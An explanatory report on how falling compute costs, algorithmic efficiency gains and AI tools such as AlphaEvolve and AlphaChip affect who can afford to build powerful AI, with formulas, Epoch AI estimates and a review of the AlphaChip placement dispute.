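# How powerful AI could change the cost, efficiency and distribution of compute, and people's willingness to build AI

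## Falling compute costs and who can build powerful AI

Compute is the computing work available for artificial intelligence (AI) and the chips, data centers and electricity that supply it. The price of computing has fallen for decades, while developers have used more and more of it for AI. AI systems trained with more compute generally perform better, and some developers hope that adding compute will lead to powerful AI, meaning AI that can act on its own, develop new technology and, given resources, maintain or improve itself. Only frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models of their time, can afford the largest training runs. If training keeps getting cheaper, many others will be able to afford runs as large as today's largest.

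The case for expecting more groups to become able to build powerful AI rests on cheaper compute and the spread of know-how. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Under Wright's law, which is broader, each doubling of the total number of units ever produced cuts the cost of a unit by a roughly constant percentage. AI techniques tend to be simple once somebody has found them, and they spread through papers, conference gossip, staff who change jobs and sometimes theft. Even a builder with no insight could in principle use the crude method of imitating evolution in a large simulated world. The code would be short, but the compute required is far out of reach today. A few more decades of cheaper hardware could supply it, and hardly anyone expects better methods to take that long. Unless something interrupts these trends, other groups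 would eventually build powerful AI after the first one did.

That last condition matters. Falling prices spread a technology partly because the largest buyers run out of profitable uses, so smaller buyers can outbid them for the next chip. If each additional chip stayed as valuable to the largest owners as the one before, perhaps because only they had powerful AI to run on it, they could keep buying and price everyone else out. A few buyers might also hoard compute for strategic reasons, governments might regulate it, and a war could raise or lower prices. Whoever builds powerful AI first may have years to use it before others follow, and in that time the AI could change the cost of compute, its efficiency, who holds it, or how many people still want to build such systems.

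Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, expressed the underlying worry as a joke in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008). He proposed a "Moore's law of mad science", under which the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every eighteen months. Researchers have since measured some of the rates relevant to this claim.

### How fast costs are falling

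Price-performance is the number of operations a dollar of hardware buys. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates in *Chip performance per dollar* that the average dollar spent on AI chips bought about 49 percent more performance each year between the start of 2023 and the end of 2025, after inflation (90 percent confidence interval: 36 to 66 percent). The increase was 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then close to 100 percent a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. The pace was similar over a longer period. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 and delivers roughly 200 times the performance. That is a 37-fold improvement in price-performance, or a little under 50 percent a year over nine years.

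These figures are averages of what the market paid, and a small buyer may get less performance for its money. The cheapest performance in the data comes from chips that Google and Amazon designed for themselves. Epoch AI prices those chips at what the two companies pay their manufacturers, and an outside customer would probably pay more.

Use has grown much faster than prices have fallen. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts the growth of training compute for frontier language models at 5 times a year since 2020 and the growth of training costs at 3.5 times a year. Compute per dollar therefore grew only about 1.4 times a year, so most of the growth in compute came from higher spending rather than cheaper hardware. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the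 cumulative total at more than the equivalent of 15 million H100s, the Nvidia chip usually used as the unit.

Better methods also make AI cheaper to train. Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability, so it doubles when the compute needed halves. Its rate of growth is poorly known. Epoch AI's newsletter post *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects estimates that mostly suggest growth of 3 to 20 times a year, with error bars from about 1.1 to 300. The author's own guess, counting all stages of training, is 10 times a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50, and he warns that it could easily change.

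Estimates vary so widely partly because one common method often relies on only a handful of models. The researcher picks a capability level, finds the models that reached it, and plots how their training compute fell over time. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used around a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating from that pair alone would imply an improvement of more than 200 million times a year. Epoch AI derives a less extreme estimate, 2 to 5 times a year, from cases like gpt-oss-20b and GPT-3. OpenAI trained these two models years apart with the same amount of compute, and gpt-oss-20b does far better on a broad test of knowledge.

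The compute needed to reach a given capability may fall faster for later builders. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, looks only at the models that reached each capability level with the least compute so far. Its weighted estimate is that the required compute falls 60-fold per year, halving about every two months. Some of that speed could come from distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger "teacher" model. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of its teacher's capabilities for 3 percent of the compute. A follower who relies on distillation needs the leader to have built the larger model, and needs access to it. Some studies that tried to exclude distilled models still found very fast rates.

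Several estimates put efficiency gains from algorithmic progress at about 3 times a year, but *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that their agreement is a coincidence, because some measure training and another measures the cost of running a finished model. The best-known training estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. The running-cost estimate comes from Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*. They found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, and they attribute a factor of about 3 a year to efficiency after removing the effects of cheaper hardware and competition between sellers. Three times a year is a reasonable, cautious assumption for calculations, but it is not a settled finding.

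### How long a later builder waits

Suppose a capability costs K to train today and a later builder has a budget of B. If price-performance improves by a factor h each year and algorithmic efficiency by a factor a, the cost after t years is K divided by (h × a) to the power t. Setting that equal to B and solving gives

t = ln(K/B) / ln(h × a).

The table works this out for a capability that costs $1 billion now and a builder with $1 million. The inputs are illustrative.

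| Price-performance (h) | Algorithmic efficiency (a) | Years until $1 million is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 3 | 4.8 |
| 1 (hardware prices stop falling) | 3 | 6.3 |
| 0.67 (hardware prices rise by half each year) | 3 | 10 |
| 1.4 | 10 | 2.6 |
| 1.4 | 1 (no further efficiency gains) | 20.5 |

The first row assumes a combined gain of 4.2 times a year, and past cases suggest that this is roughly right. Training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of pictures, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a combined gain of nearly 3.8 times a year. GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price, a gain of about 3.2 times a year.

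Falling chip prices shorten the wait much less than efficiency gains do. Stopping the fall in chip prices would add a year and a half to the wait, while stopping efficiency gains would add almost sixteen years. If an interruption affected only prices, hardware prices would have to triple every year to cancel a threefold annual efficiency gain and leave the later builder waiting forever. The formula leaves out staff, data and failed experiments, so a real builder would need more money than one successful run costs.

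### Efficiency gains that depend on scale

Because so much depends on a, it matters whether small builders get the same a as large ones. Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithmic efficiency in pre-training rose 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Pre-training is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a large body of data. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the sources of this gain but could not find most of it at small scale.

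The researchers took a small Transformer, the design behind current language models, replaced its modern components one at a time with older ones, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same accuracy. Most single improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 2. All of them together, including the switch from the LSTM, the design that Transformers replaced, reduced it by a factor of 7.9, less than the 21.7 predicted by multiplying the separate gains. Including estimates from the literature for improvements the researchers had not tested raised the total to about 76.

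The rest appeared when they trained both designs at a range of sizes. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with compute, from about 8 times at an easy accuracy threshold to 29 times at a harder one. At 1.3 × 10²² operations, their figure for a 2023 training budget, the extrapolated total gain is 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, 88 percent of that gain comes from the move to the Transformer and a later correction in how developers divide compute between a bigger model and more data. Both changes help more in larger runs. At 10¹⁶ operations, the gain over the decade might be only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain from Moore's law over the same period. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that algorithmic progress has favored developers with large budgets, and that smaller developers have seen gains much closer to those from hardware.

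The small end of these experiments is very small, though, at 10¹⁶ operations. Epoch AI estimates that 100 H100s running for two months perform around 10²³ operations. At the 2025 price of $26,000 each, $1 million buys 38 of them, so even the modest builder in the table could perform more than a million times as many operations as the small experiments. That builder has far less compute than a frontier developer but is well within the range where Transformers are worth using.

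The finding also poses a more serious problem for the formula. The Transformer's measured advantage kept growing because training runs kept growing. A later builder who wants to reproduce a fixed capability gets the advantage at that level only once, and today's cost K already includes it. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate the problem with a series of increasingly large models that use mixture-of-experts, a design in which only part of the model works on each input. The series' efficiency rises about 63 percent a year when measured against LSTMs, but is a constant factor of 2 when measured against an ordinary Transformer. A historical rate of 3 may therefore overstate what a later builder can expect, and the table's last row shows how long the wait becomes if nobody finds new improvements.

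That row marks a boundary but is a poor forecast. The largest LSTM runs in the experiments used less than 10¹⁷ operations, so the headline numbers are extrapolated over five orders of magnitude or more. Epoch AI also points out that capabilities improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, which better data would explain more easily than scale. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, compared model improvements since GPT-2 with improvements in open data collections over roughly the same years. On what they call a naive interpretation, better data accounts for most of the progress from 2019 to 2024. If so, the outlook for small builders is less bleak, because anyone can download an open data collection, though not the data that frontier developers prepare and keep private.

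### Why the leader can stay ahead

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of falling costs. The access effect lets more actors reach a given capability, and the performance effect lets every actor, including the richest, reach a higher one. So when the cost of a capability falls from a billion dollars to a million, the actors who can newly afford it do not become equal to those who could already afford it.

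Their model links two functions. Price-performance determines how many operations a given amount of money buys, and algorithmic efficiency determines how much performance those operations produce. Both improve with time. If a large developer, a mid-sized company and an individual each have a fixed budget, the large developer is the first to reach the level of performance at which some capability X appears. After further improvements the mid-sized company reaches it, and eventually the individual does. By then the large developer has long since moved on to capabilities that neither of the others can train, so the order of the three has not changed even though they all have X.

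The gap widens as leaders' budgets grow. If the leader's training costs keep growing by a factor of 3.5 a year, the capability that first appears a year from now will cost $3.5 billion. With the inputs in the table's first row, the builder with $1 million then reaches it 5.7 years after it first appears, compared with 4.8 years for today's capability, so the builder falls further behind even while advancing. Leaders also keep some of their improvements secret. OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost none of this about GPT-4 in 2023.

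The lead shrinks where performance hits a ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99 percent accuracy since the early 2000s, so spending more on that task no longer buys a useful lead. But in trading or litigation, a slight edge over the opponent can win most of the reward. Whether powerful AI will hit a ceiling like the one in digit recognition is an open question. For dangerous capabilities, the follower's absolute level may matter more than its distance from the leader. Pilz and colleagues suggest that leaders could use their stronger models for defense, such as by finding security holes before others use weaker models to exploit them, but they doubt that this works everywhere. Even a very good protein model may not find a cure for a toxin that a somewhat weaker model helped to design.

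Some followers never need to train a model. Anyone can download and run the trained parameters of an open-weight model, so releasing one gives others its capabilities immediately and irreversibly, however much it cost to train. Thieves who copy a model's parameters also get its capabilities without training it. The formula does not apply in either case.

### What could slow the trend without AI's help

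The lead time of an AI project, from planning it to deploying its product, grows with the project's scale, according to Epoch AI. Renting chips for a training run of up to $30 million involves almost no wait. Buying $30 million to $1 billion worth of chips takes about half a year. A new data center at around $3 billion takes one to two years, and a very large one with its own power plant takes two to three. At $300 billion, the industry would need new chip factories, which take four or five years. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore adds about a year.

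According to this argument, investors will fund compute one step at a time, waiting to see what the product earns before deciding on the next step, rather than commit a trillion dollars up front. Longer lead times therefore lengthen every step. OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, and that stock was growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but Epoch AI expects the delays to push this back to around 2035.

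The estimate is rough and comes with the caveat that the effect could be half as large. xAI built its first Colossus data center in 122 days, a job that normally takes one to two years. Investors might also learn to judge returns from benchmarks without waiting for sales. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from roughly 6 times in 2023. Epoch AI sees some evidence of a further slowdown, but the evidence is not statistically significant, and the slowdown may only be a lull between chip generations.

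These delays mainly affect the leaders. Someone who rents a few hundred chips does not wait for a factory, so slower progress at the frontier could let followers close some of the gap. The delays would still affect followers indirectly. If Wright's law holds, chip prices would fall more slowly because fewer chips were made, and if efficiency gains depend on scale, smaller training runs would produce fewer gains for anyone to copy. A shortage of good training text, limits on electricity or tighter secrecy could slow progress further, without AI playing any part.

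### Four ways AI could change the course

AI can act on each term of the formula, and on one thing outside it.

The first channel is cost, which is h in the formula. AI could make compute cheaper by helping to design chips or run factories. But if AI earns a lot of money, its owners will want more chips than the industry can quickly supply, which could push prices up, as happened with memory in 2026. How far prices move depends on an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1 percent change in another. If a 1 percent price rise brings only 0.5 percent more chips to market, the elasticity of supply is 0.5, and getting 10 percent more chips takes a price rise of about 20 percent.

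Powerful AI could also help developers use compute more efficiently. AI systems can search for better training methods or for faster kernels, the small programs that each carry out one basic operation on a chip, such as multiplying matrices. If better AI then finds the next improvements sooner, the result might be self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps speeding up without growth in outside inputs such as human labor. Who benefits depends on whether other developers learn of the discoveries. Pilz and colleagues note that leading developers could use large numbers of automated researchers to improve their own hardware and algorithms, which would widen their lead.

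The third channel, distribution, affects B and whether a budget can buy compute at all. AI revenue can concentrate chips in a few companies, and export controls can prevent buyers from getting chips even when they have the money.

The formula doesn't include the fourth channel, willingness. It gives the date when a builder could afford to train powerful AI, on the assumption that somebody will then want to. Experience with AI might make people more eager to build it, or scare them away from building it. Companies can pause development, voters can reject a data center, and whoever gets powerful AI first might try to stop others from building it.

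## AI that speeds up training code: AlphaEvolve and later systems

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, is the best-documented case of AI helping to use compute more efficiently. It uses Gemini language models to rewrite programs, and the programs it has improved include part of the code that trains Gemini.

### How AlphaEvolve works

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a loop that runs on its own once a person has set it up.

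1. The person supplies a working program, marks the parts that AlphaEvolve may change, and writes an evaluator, a function that runs any version of the program and returns one or more scores.
2. AlphaEvolve picks an earlier version from its database, adds a few others as inspiration, and puts them into a prompt along with their scores.
3. A language model answers with edits, each consisting of a stretch of old code and its replacement.
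4. AlphaEvolve applies the edits and runs the evaluator, starting with cheap tests so that broken programs drop out early.
5. The new version goes into the database with its scores, and the next round begins.

The database favors high-scoring programs but also keeps some that differ from them, because a search that builds only on the current best program tends to get stuck. A fast model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, supplies most of the suggestions, and the slower Gemini 2.0 Pro supplies occasional better ones. AlphaEvolve did worse when the researchers ran it with only a small model. Better language models should therefore improve AlphaEvolve, which could in turn help train better models, but whether this loop could sustain itself depends on much more than code.

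AlphaEvolve can work on a problem only if an automated evaluator can score the candidate solutions, which rules out anything that needs experiments by hand. Timing a kernel is easy, but finding out whether a new training method still helps in a very large run is slow and expensive, even if a computer does all the scoring.

### What it saved at Google

Google's data centers use a program called Borg to assign jobs to machines. A machine that has run out of memory can't accept another job, even if most of its processors are idle. AlphaEvolve wrote a short rule for ranking the available machines. Let c be the fraction of a machine's free processor capacity that the job would use, and m the fraction of its free memory. The machine's score is

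−(c + m + m/c + c/m),

and higher scores are better. The last two terms add up to 2 when c and m are equal and to more when they differ, so the rule prefers machines where the job would use up both resources at the same rate. Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 4 gigabytes of memory. A machine with 8 processors and 16 gigabytes free scores −2.5. One with 4 processors and 40 gigabytes free scores −5.8, because the job would take half of its processors and leave most of its memory stranded.

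Novikov and colleagues tested the rule in a simulator, checked it on recent workloads that the search had not seen, and then deployed it across Google. It recovers 0.7 percent of the company's computing resources on average. That is a lot of machines at Google's scale, and the company can use them to do more computing rather than to buy less hardware. But the gain is one-time, and it equals only about six days of progress if the price-performance of AI chips improves by 49 percent a year, as Epoch AI estimates. The rule also covers only processors and memory, so the recovered capacity may include few AI chips.

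The saving in AI training came from a kernel for multiplying matrices. The kernel cuts large matrices into tiles, and badly chosen tile sizes leave the chip waiting for data. Engineers had been writing rules by hand for choosing the sizes, or searching again for every new matrix shape. AlphaEvolve looked for a better rule, scoring each one by the kernel's running time on TPUs, Google's own AI chips. It could change only the tile sizes, so a bad suggestion could slow the kernel down but not make its answers wrong. The rule it found made the kernel 23 percent faster on average than the experts' version and cut Gemini's training time by 1 percent. According to the paper, the search took days, where engineers would have needed months. Google DeepMind's announcement of the system, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), puts the engineers' time at weeks.

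AlphaEvolve also sped up a kernel for attention, the central operation in a Transformer, by 32 percent. The kernel was part of a trained model already in use, so the gain lowers the cost of running AI, not of training it. Neither speed-up used the paper's headline mathematical result, a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications instead of 49.

### Why a 23 percent gain became 1 percent

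The kernel takes up only a small part of the training time. If a part takes share s of the total time and becomes k times as fast, the speed-up of the whole is

1 / ((1 − s) + s/k).

Here 1 − s is the time that stays the same and s/k is what remains of the improved part. This is Amdahl's law. With k = 1.23 and a total saving of 1 percent, s is 0.01 / (1 − 1/1.23), or about 5 percent. Even if the kernel had taken no time at all, the saving would therefore have been only about 5 percent of the total time.

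| Share of total time (s) | Part 1.23 times as fast | Part 10 times as fast | Part takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.01 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 50% | 1.10 | 1.82 | 2 |
| 90% | 1.20 | 5.26 | 10 |

A faster kernel lets chips get through the same number of training operations sooner, so each dollar of chip time buys more operations. For a later builder, this is worth as much as an equal gain in algorithmic efficiency. A saving of 1 percent shortens the 4.8-year wait in the earlier example by two and a half days, if the later builder gets the saving too. A developer would need about 110 separate savings of 1 percent every year to match a threefold yearly gain in efficiency.

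### What has followed since

Google now uses AlphaEvolve much more widely. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), a May update, it has become a regular tool in TPU design. It also took two days to find better rules for managing cache (the small, fast memory close to a processor), a job that used to take people months. The update gives no new figure for Gemini's training time or for recovered computing resources, so the 1 percent figure from 2025 remains the public evidence on Google's own training runs.

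The update's most striking training results come from customers. Klarna, a payments company, doubled the training speed of one of its largest Transformers. If the whole gain came from faster code, AlphaEvolve must have improved parts that took at least half of the running time. Schrödinger, which makes software for chemists, made its models of atomic forces about four times faster to train and run. Google is advertising a product, and it doesn't say how well anyone had tuned the code beforehand. Still, it's plausible that ordinary companies gained more than Google did, because specialists had already spent years on Gemini's kernels.

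Meta has built a similar system for its own data centers. *KernelEvolve* (2025) describes AI that writes, debugs and tunes kernels for chips from Nvidia, AMD and Meta, cutting the work from weeks to hours and speeding up some programs as much as 17-fold. It is hard to infer the typical gain from that maximum. The range of chips may matter more than the speedup, because a chip is of little use for a model if nobody has written the kernels the model needs. If AI can write them cheaply, builders could choose whichever chips cost least.

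### From 3 times to 52 times at Anthropic

Anthropic has reported a far larger speed-up on a test it repeats with every model it releases. It gives the model code that trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

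Code can become 52 times as fast only if at least 98 percent of its original running time was avoidable. A frontier developer's real training code is very unlikely to contain that much waste, and Anthropic warns against reading the figure as a real-world training speed-up. The comparison between models is more informative, as a model from April 2026 sped up the same starting code many times more than one from eleven months earlier. The test covers only the kind of work that AlphaEvolve does, in which someone else has set the goal and a computer can measure success.

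Anthropic has also had Claude research how a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two researchers spent about a week on the problem and closed 23 percent of the gap between a poor baseline and the best result they could hope for. A group of Claude agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 worth of compute. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models. Gundlach and colleagues found that the gains from some improvements change greatly with scale, so an AI that tests thousands of ideas on small models may find many that don't work on larger ones.

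Anthropic's R&D Automation Index covers a wider range of work. It rates research and development tasks on a scale from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (AI works with no human in the loop). At level 4 the AI "leads", completing most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Claude led 26 percent of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent was at level 3 or above, where AI at least does large parts of a task under close direction. None was at level 5. Anthropic derived the ratings from Slack messages and other internal records, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, so the index may underweight decisions that people make without writing much down.

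The index doesn't measure speed. If the work that Claude leads used to take 26 percent of everyone's time and now took none, the partial speed-up formula would give an overall speed-up of 1.35 times. If supervising Claude took people half as long as doing the work once did, the overall speed-up would be 1.15 times.

### Has research as a whole doubled in speed?

Anthropic wrote in its April 2026 system card for Mythos Preview, the report that accompanied the model, that the acceleration of its overall progress was "well short of a sustained, AI-attributable doubling." It said the gains were mainly in engineering, with less effect on research judgment. Thomas Kwa (2026), who quotes this passage, notes that Anthropic has not published the method behind this estimate.

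Outsiders have reason to want to see the method. METR, an organization that measures how well AI handles long tasks, reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and concluded that the report's evidence did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR (2026) considered the report's staff survey weak evidence, partly because of its size and the framing of its questions. It also objected that the report had not accounted for the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially well before automating all of it. Such surveys have a poor record. In an earlier METR trial, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had made them about 20 percent slower. In a newer Anthropic poll, from March 2026, the median of 130 research staff put their output at around 4 times what it would be without AI. Anthropic expects the true figure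 was somewhat lower.

Kwa, who works at METR but gives only his own opinion, based his estimate on the amount of code instead. Anthropic's engineers merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had before coding agents. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, the partial speed-up formula gives 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/8), or 1.8 times, and even instant code could not raise the total above 2. But the formula assumes that the same research always needs the same amount of code. Researchers who can produce code faster may write more of it for each idea, such as code to run additional experiments. Kwa therefore used a standard economic model, the Cobb-Douglas production function, in which output is proportional to the amount of code raised to the power of coding's original share of the time. That gives 8 to the power 0.5, or 2.8 times as much research per person.

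The estimate stays between about 2.6 and 3.1 across most of the range Kwa considers for how well code can replace other kinds of work. It depends more on the value of the code. If AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, the estimate falls to between 2.3 and 2.7, and if AI also needs 1.8 times as many lines to do the same job, it falls to between 1.8 and 2.1. People also use AI to write code they would never have bothered to write by hand, and some of it barely helps. Kwa settles on about 2.5, assuming that AI doesn't help with the rest of a researcher's work.

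More research per person doesn't speed up progress in proportion, because experiments also need compute. Kwa uses Ryan Greenblatt's rule of thumb that the pace of progress rises with labor to the power 0.55 and with compute to the power 0.45. If each researcher produces 2.8 times as much, overall progress is about 1.8 times as fast. Doubling the pace would take 3.5 times the output per researcher. Researchers could therefore write eight times as much code without doubling the pace of progress, although 1.8 is not obviously "well short" of 2. The estimate depends on Greenblatt's exponent for labor and on a guess about how researchers once spent their time. Others at METR disagree with the conclusion, and only Claude has checked the mathematics.

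Anthropic's April finding may already be out of date. The educational site Globaia cites a METR assessment of Anthropic, which it dates to November 2026, and says METR estimated that progress at one lab had "about doubled". This summary is secondhand and deserves caution. A doubled pace would not by itself contradict Anthropic's finding, which concerned only the acceleration due to AI. Progress also speeds up when a company buys more chips or hires more people.

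### Who gets the gains

How much a later builder gains from these improvements depends largely on whether they spread beyond the company that finds them. Suppose AI makes efficiency improve 1.8 times as fast everywhere. A yearly gain of 3 times becomes about 7 times, and the wait in the earlier example falls from 4.8 years to 3. If the leader keeps the extra gains to itself, the builder still waits 4.8 years, and after one year the leader would need less than half as much compute as the builder for the same result.

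The method behind AlphaEvolve spread quickly. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) lists three similar open-source systems that appeared after it: OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and DeepEvolve. Another, *CodeEvolve* (2025), matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on 5 of 9 benchmarks within about five months of Google's announcement, and did well with open-weight models. The benchmarks are algorithm problems, so they don't show whether CodeEvolve could tune Gemini's kernels as well. But the results suggest that the search method alone probably won't give Google a lasting lead. Google also offers AlphaEvolve to other companies through Google Cloud.

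The discoveries themselves are harder to reuse elsewhere. Novikov and colleagues published the scheduling rule in full, so anyone can copy it, but the search fitted it to Google's workloads. The tiling rule fits Google's chips and the matrix shapes its teams use. Someone with different hardware would do better to run a new search than to copy the old result. Leaks and departing staff probably matter more for general ideas, such as a better architecture, which a person can explain in an afternoon and which work on any chip. Many small adjustments to private code are harder to pass on.

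A small builder can run its own search only where testing takes little compute. Timing a kernel takes a few chips and little time, so a builder with open tools may catch up quickly on this kind of work. Testing a new training method, however, means training models. AlphaEvolve's designers consider it practical to spend around 100 compute-hours on each candidate. At that rate, testing a thousand candidates would occupy all 38 of the H100s that $1 million buys for almost four months. By comparison, Raj reports that Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents working on its main internal platform at any given time in August 2026. Imitation can give followers the same search method and perhaps models nearly as good, but they would still have far less compute for testing what the models propose.

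## AI that designs chips: AlphaChip and design agents

AlphaEvolve and similar systems get more work out of existing chips. AI can also help design new ones, and a better or earlier chip raises price-performance, which is h in the formula. Google has used AI to lay out parts of its TPUs since 2020. By 2026, the three companies that dominate chip design software (Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens) were all offering language-model agents.

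### From specification to working chip

A chip starts as a specification of what it must compute, how fast and with how much power. Architects decide which units it needs and how data moves between them. Engineers write the logic as code, and verification engineers test it for errors. Software turns the code into a netlist, a list of components and their connections, and physical designers place and wire the components. At tape-out, they send the finished layout to a factory. The factory prints it onto silicon in many layers by shining light through patterned masks, a process called lithography. The chips then need packaging and testing.

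| Stage | Typical time | Where AI helps |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Ten months or more | Agents that propose and simulate designs, mostly in research |
| Logic and verification | Four to six months | Commercial agents that write, test and debug code |
| Layout | Months | AlphaChip, and optimizers inside commercial tools |
| Manufacture, packaging and testing | Several months | Preparing masks, finding defects |

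These times are rough, and the stages overlap. The first comes from Sankaralingam's *Computer Architecture's AlphaZero Moment* (2026). The second is Synopsys's own estimate, reported in Tom's Hardware's *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026* (2026). Layout takes months largely because designers have to try many versions, and evaluating each one can take the software up to 72 hours.

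### How AlphaChip places circuit blocks

A chip consists of dozens of blocks, such as a memory controller or a computing core. Each block contains macros, which are large components such as memory arrays, and up to millions of tiny logic gates called standard cells. Badly placed macros make the wires longer, which slows the chip and wastes power. There are more than 10²⁵⁰⁰ ways to place 1,000 clusters of components on a grid with 1,000 positions.

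AlphaChip is Google's name for the method described in *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, *Nature*, 2021). It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from a numerical reward for its actions.

1. A neural network reads the netlist and the positions of the macros placed so far.
2. It chooses a free grid cell for the next macro, and repeats this until it has placed them all.
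3. A conventional method then places the standard cells in clusters, roughly as if springs connected them.
4. The program calculates the reward and adjusts the network to make high-scoring choices more likely.

The reward is

R = −wirelength − λ × congestion − γ × density.

Congestion measures how many wires must share the same space, and density measures how tightly the components are packed. The researchers set both weights, λ and γ, to 0.01. These measures are quick to compute but only a proxy for the power, speed and size of the finished chip. AlphaChip also gets no reward until it has placed the last macro, which makes it hard to determine which of its choices were good. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) criticizes AlphaChip's low sample efficiency, meaning it needs many attempts to learn.

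Pre-training is supposed to make up for this. The researchers trained the network on 20 blocks for 48 hours, then trained it further on each new block for up to six hours. They reported layouts "superior or comparable" to those of human experts on every key measure.

Their results for five TPU blocks are more modest than that phrase suggests. AlphaChip's worst timing violation was smaller than the human designers' on all five blocks, but its total timing violation was larger on three. Together, its layouts used 3.8 percent less power and 2.6 percent less area. Most of the savings came from one block, and without it they were 0.9 and 0.3 percent. Even if a 3.8 percent power saving lowered the whole cost of computing by as much, it would equal only about five weeks of progress at Epoch AI's estimated rate of 49 percent a year. Saving months of engineers' time could matter more.

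### The dispute over AlphaChip

Critics doubted that AlphaChip was better than older methods. In 2022, a group inside Google claimed that simulated annealing, a decades-old method, did better. It makes random changes to a layout and keeps those that improve it, along with some that make it worse so that it doesn't get stuck. A Google committee declined to publish the study, saying that the experiments didn't support its conclusions. In 2023, a team led by Chung-Kuan Cheng and Andrew Kahng at the University of California, San Diego, also reported poor results for AlphaChip.

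Igor Markov, a chip-design researcher and co-author of the Google study, reviewed both studies and alleged selective reporting and other bad practices in the *Nature* paper. In *That Chip Has Sailed*, Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) deny this and complain that Markov didn't disclose his part in one of the studies or his job at Synopsys, which sells competing tools. *Nature* investigated, ran a second peer review, and in September 2024 published an addendum without retracting anything. That counts against the accusations of misconduct, but it doesn't show how AlphaChip compares with today's best alternatives.

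Goldie and colleagues had more specific objections to the San Diego study. The San Diego team had not pre-trained AlphaChip, had given it a twentieth as many processes for gathering experience, had stopped training too early, and had tested it on chips designed for older manufacturing technology than Google's. These objections were reasonable. On one open-source processor, AlphaChip without pre-training took 48 hours to approach the result that the pre-trained version reached in six.

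The San Diego team then repeated its tests for the late-2025 version of *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023). This time they used the pre-trained model that Google had released, nearly ten times as many experience-gathering processes, and twice the recommended number of training rounds. They also added test chips for a 7-nanometer process. The tests covered three processor designs, each in three manufacturing technologies, for a total of nine cases.

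Annealing got the best score on AlphaChip's own proxy in six cases, and AlphaChip in the other three. AlphaChip beat annealing on total timing in more than half of the cases but usually produced longer wires. A commercial tool from Cadence had the shortest wires in eight of the nine. The 7-nanometer version of a four-core processor called BlackParrot was one of AlphaChip's weaker results:

| Method | Wire length (meters) | Total timing violation (nanoseconds) | Time (hours) |
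|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, pre-trained | 8.9 | 1,449 | 58 |
| Simulated annealing | 7.3 | 425 | 10 |
| Cadence's tool | 6.1 | 240 | 0.65 |
| Human experts | 6.5 | 357 | Under 12 |

AlphaChip also needed far more computing. On the 45-nanometer version of BlackParrot, it used the equivalent of about 21,500 processor-hours, compared with about 900 for annealing and fewer than 3 for Cadence's tool. The proxy score used as its reward may be part of the problem. Among 30 good layouts of another processor, those with better proxy scores tended to have somewhat shorter wires but hardly any better timing.

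Some of Google's results held up. Cheng and colleagues beat the proxy score of Google's reference run on the one test case Google has released, so the public software works. Pre-training also let AlphaChip finish a large design on which training from scratch had failed, but on three smaller cases pre-training didn't save the time Google had reported. As far as Cheng and colleagues know, nobody outside Google had published a successful reproduction of the *Nature* claims by November 2025. Goldie and colleagues answer that a second team inside Google reproduced them before Google released the code.

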